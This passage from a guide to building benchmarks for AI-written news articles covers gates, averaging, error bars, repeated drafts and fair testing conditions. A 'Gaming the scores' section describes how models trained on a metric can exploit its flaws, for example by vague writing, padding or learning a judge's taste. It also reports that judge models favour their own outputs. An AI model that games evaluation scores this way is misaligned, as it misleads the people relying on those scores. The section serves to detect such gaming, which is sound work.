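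Weights are still useful for choosing between tolerable faults, such as a missing supporting fact and a clumsy opening. Before adopting a set of weights, a builder should work out which trade-offs each one allows a writer to make. Chen and colleagues, for example, set GAMUT's weights so that an answer with only the essential content would roughly pass.

A gate is a condition that an article must meet to pass, whatever its other scores. The bridge test could have three gates: no serious error, no altered quotation, and no omission of the 2024 recommendation. The bridge article fails the first two, so it would score zero. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses a gate in a machining task, where a design that would make the cutting tool collide with the part scores zero however closely it resembles the right shape.

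*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) shows how an average score can hide a serious failure. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks, each with a trap that an experienced person would notice. In one, a manager wants a performance plan for an employee who turns out to be a protected whistleblower. A response that misses the main problem scores zero. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, caught the main problem on only 27.9% of tasks, but the responses that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria. Averaging the criteria would have given those responses substantial credit despite the failure.

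However, a gate gives the bridge article the same zero for one changed word inside quotation marks as it gives an entirely invented article, so a model can improve a great deal before its score changes. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, keeps more information about how badly a model failed by subtracting points for bad moves and letting the total fall below zero.

Gates also magnify grading mistakes. If a checker correctly accepts 94% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in 92% of error-free articles with 40 claims, and a gate that allows no errors will fail those articles. A person therefore has to confirm every failure.

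The third option is to report the scores separately. In a test on questions about images, Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it covered the essential facts and contradicted nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar accuracy (46.9% and 44.1%), but Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 58.8%). A newsroom with few editors might well prefer a model that contradicts the facts less often, even if it leaves more of them out. Both of these models are now old.

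Separate scores don't produce a ranking, and some readers will average them anyway. A developer can also advertise whichever score flatters its model.

| Method | Bridge article | Dull article |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 79% | 74% |
| Weighted average (60/20/20) | 82% | 85% |
| Gates, then plain average | 0 | 74% |
| Separate scores: fidelity, coverage, quality | 85%, 73%, 80%; two serious errors and one altered quotation | 100%, 73%, 50%; no errors |

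A newsroom choosing a model can sensibly compare the share of articles that pass the gates, with the separate scores shown beside it. People have to spend time confirming the failures, and they have to debate where the gates belong. Li and colleagues found that newsrooms define the same values differently, so a benchmark should publish results for each gate and let users drop the gates they don't need.

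### How many files a comparison needs

Suppose a model's articles pass the gates on 90% of files. The usual 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of files. The margin is about 17 percentage points with 12 files, the number of tasks in Editorial Craft, and about 4 points with 200 files.

A margin of 17 points around 90% reaches 107%, which is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that this formula relies on an approximation that works badly with fewer than a few hundred items. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 65% to 99% for a model that passes on 11 files out of 12.

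The usual formula works worst when a model passes every time, because it gives a margin of error of zero. Lonkar gives the exact limit for independent trials. After 12 passes out of 12, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 files with no failures.

Comparing two models takes more files still. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number needed. Suppose one model's true pass rate is 90% and another's is 85%, and the builder wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each model writes from its own set of files:

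n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680 files per model

Fewer files are needed if both models write from the same ones, because a hard file tends to be hard for both. Suppose only the better model passes on 8% of files, only the other passes on 3%, and both get the same result on the rest. Then about 340 shared files are enough to reliably detect the 5-point gap. With 100 shared files and a similar amount of disagreement, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more.

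Few builders can prepare 340 files when each needs three editors and two trial articles. A smaller test can still detect large differences between models. Counting errors gives more information than grading each article pass or fail, but a small test still can't rank closely matched models.

Ranking many models adds another problem, because each extra comparison is another chance to mistake luck for skill. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models, all now old, on a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. A question-by-question comparison might have confirmed some of those gaps, but only overall scores were public. Even so, a builder with 30 files should be very reluctant to publish a ranking from first to sixth.

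### Why claims in one article don't count separately

Counting claims instead of articles can make the sample seem larger than it is. Twelve articles with 40 claims each give 480 claims, and if 90% are supported, the formula gives a margin of only 2.7 points.

That figure is too small because errors in an article come in groups. A writer who confuses the two inspection reports may get the date, the condition score and the repair estimate wrong in one go. A confusing file can also cause trouble throughout an article. The 480 claims are therefore worth fewer independent ones:

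Effective number = number of claims / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of claims per article, and r is the correlation between claims in the same article. If r is 0.2, the 480 claims give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the margin grows to 8 points.

Miller found an effect of this size on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times larger. On another reading test the increase was only 10%, so a builder has to measure the effect. The mistake appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

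The simplest remedy is to give each article one score and measure how much the scores vary between files. If the test includes both a news version and a feature version of the Sallow Bridge file, the articles from both belong in one group. This isn't enough for a test with 12 files. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected formula also fails when there are few groups.

### Several drafts from the same file

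Suppose two models each write five drafts from each of 100 files, and 90% of each model's drafts pass. Model C always passes on 90 files and always fails on the other ten. Model D has a 10% chance of failing on any draft, whatever the file. All five drafts pass on 90% of files for Model C but on only about 59% for Model D.

The average pass rate estimates how likely a single draft is to pass. The share of files on which every draft passes matters more to a newsroom that regenerates a story whenever new facts arrive. Model C's failures might also be easier to manage, if its editors can learn which kinds of story not to give it. The worst draft shows how serious an error could reach an editor. It tends to get worse as the number of drafts rises, so every model has to produce the same number.

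The best evidence on consistency comes from much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The last column below shows what that figure would be if wrong answers occurred at random.

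| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16 correct if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The gap between the first and last models is 6.6 points on a single try and 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. But all four models did much better than random errors would predict, because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. A model's consistency therefore can't be worked out from its average and has to be measured with repeated runs.

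These percentages don't carry over to news articles. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. An article can also contain many more errors than a one-word answer.

Their method does carry over. Suppose a model writes six drafts of the bridge report and five pass. Of the 15 ways to pick four of the six drafts, five include only passing drafts, so the estimated chance that four drafts all pass is one in three.

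Scoring more drafts per file makes each file's average steadier, but it doesn't remove the need for more files. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance, and no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, just to get steadier scores, because doing so can change the quality of the answers as well as their spread.

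### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every model should get the same assignment, file and word limit. A shared prompt can still favour the model its author tested it on, so the builder should write a second version of the prompt in advance and check that the ranking stays the same.

Models should not have search or other tools when a test uses a closed file. If a test needs tools, every model should have the same ones. Cheng and colleagues, for example, gave all their models the same search engine.

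The report has to name the exact model version and its settings, especially how much reasoning the model does before it answers. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3% of groups at its low reasoning setting and 67.6% at its highest, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both. If one model is run on high and another on low, the difference in their scores could come from the setting.

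The builder also needs to decide, before the test starts, how to score refusals and unfinished articles. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points, and they also published the scores without that penalty.

The judge model should come from a developer with no model in the test. Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models scored their own responses about 3% higher, on average, than other models' responses, and a judge might also favour other models from the same company. If every large developer has a model in the test, the next best option is a panel of judges from several developers. People should check a sample of the verdicts, including some on articles that passed.

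Most of the files should stay hidden, and new ones should replace them over time in case they leak. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the public questions as on the full set, so outsiders can try the test without seeing most of it.

### Gaming the scores

A developer can raise most of these scores without making a model a better journalist. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training a model to raise a score is enough to exploit the score's flaws. Doing so usually lowers some other score, which is a strong reason to publish several.

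| Score | How to raise it cheaply | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Write little, and keep it vague | Low coverage |
| Errors per 1,000 words | Pad the article with remarks that make no claims | Few claims per 100 words |
| Coverage | Cram in every fact | Irrelevant facts and low marks for structure |
| Exact quotations | Quote nobody | Far fewer quotations than journalists use |
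| Attribution | Add "according to" to every sentence | Sources named for undisputed records |
| Quality mark | Learn the judge model's taste | Editors' marks stay flat while the judge's rise |
| Passing every time | Write nearly the same safe article from each file | Similar openings and structure across unrelated files |
| Any score | Train on the public files | A drop on the hidden files |

Developers can also choose what to submit. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model and publishes only the best result, that score is partly luck and will probably fall when somebody else runs the same version on new files. Picking the best of several drafts has the same problem. An independent tester can prevent both by running every model and keeping every draft. Kaggle runs all the evaluations in the benchmark suite described by Cheng and colleagues, but it isn't fully independent because Google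 owns it and has its own models in the comparison.

A scoring rule that counts only correct answers can reward guessing. On Cheng and colleagues' test of factual recall, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer far more often, and it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3. A news benchmark would also reward guessing if it gave marks for explaining what cracked the beams of Sallow Bridge, because the file doesn't include the cause.

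### A reporting form

Lonkar proposes a card that lists the minimum a benchmark should disclose, including how its builders sampled the documents and which software they ran. The form below adapts the card to news articles. Every entry in the right-hand column is invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Files | Version 3; 200 fictional and 60 real, all hidden; no two about the same event |
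| Assignment | News report of up to 250 words; full prompt published |
| Model | Model A, exact version and test date; high reasoning setting, default temperature, no tools |
| Drafts | Five per file, all kept; refusals count as failures |
| Graders | Judge model from a developer with no model in the test; people confirmed every failure and checked 10% of passes |
| Gates | No serious error, no altered quotation, no missing fact that the editors made compulsory |
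| First drafts that passed, fictional files | 180 of 200: 90% (95% interval 85% to 93%) |
| First drafts that passed, real files | 48 of 60: 80% (68% to 88%) |
| Files on which all five drafts passed | 148 of 200 fictional, 36 of 60 real |
| Worst draft | Four errors, two of them serious; article published in full |
| Fidelity | Fictional 98%, or 0.3 errors per article; real 97%, or 0.6 |
| Coverage | 81%; journalists writing from the same files averaged 80% |
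| Required pairs broken | 9 in 200 first drafts on fictional files |
| Quality | Editors' average 3.7 out of 5, journalists' articles 4.1; each editor's marks attached |
| Comparison with Model B | 2 points more passes on the same 200 fictional files (−3 to 7); no clear difference |
| Interests | Who paid for the test, who ran it, and which developers saw any files beforehand |
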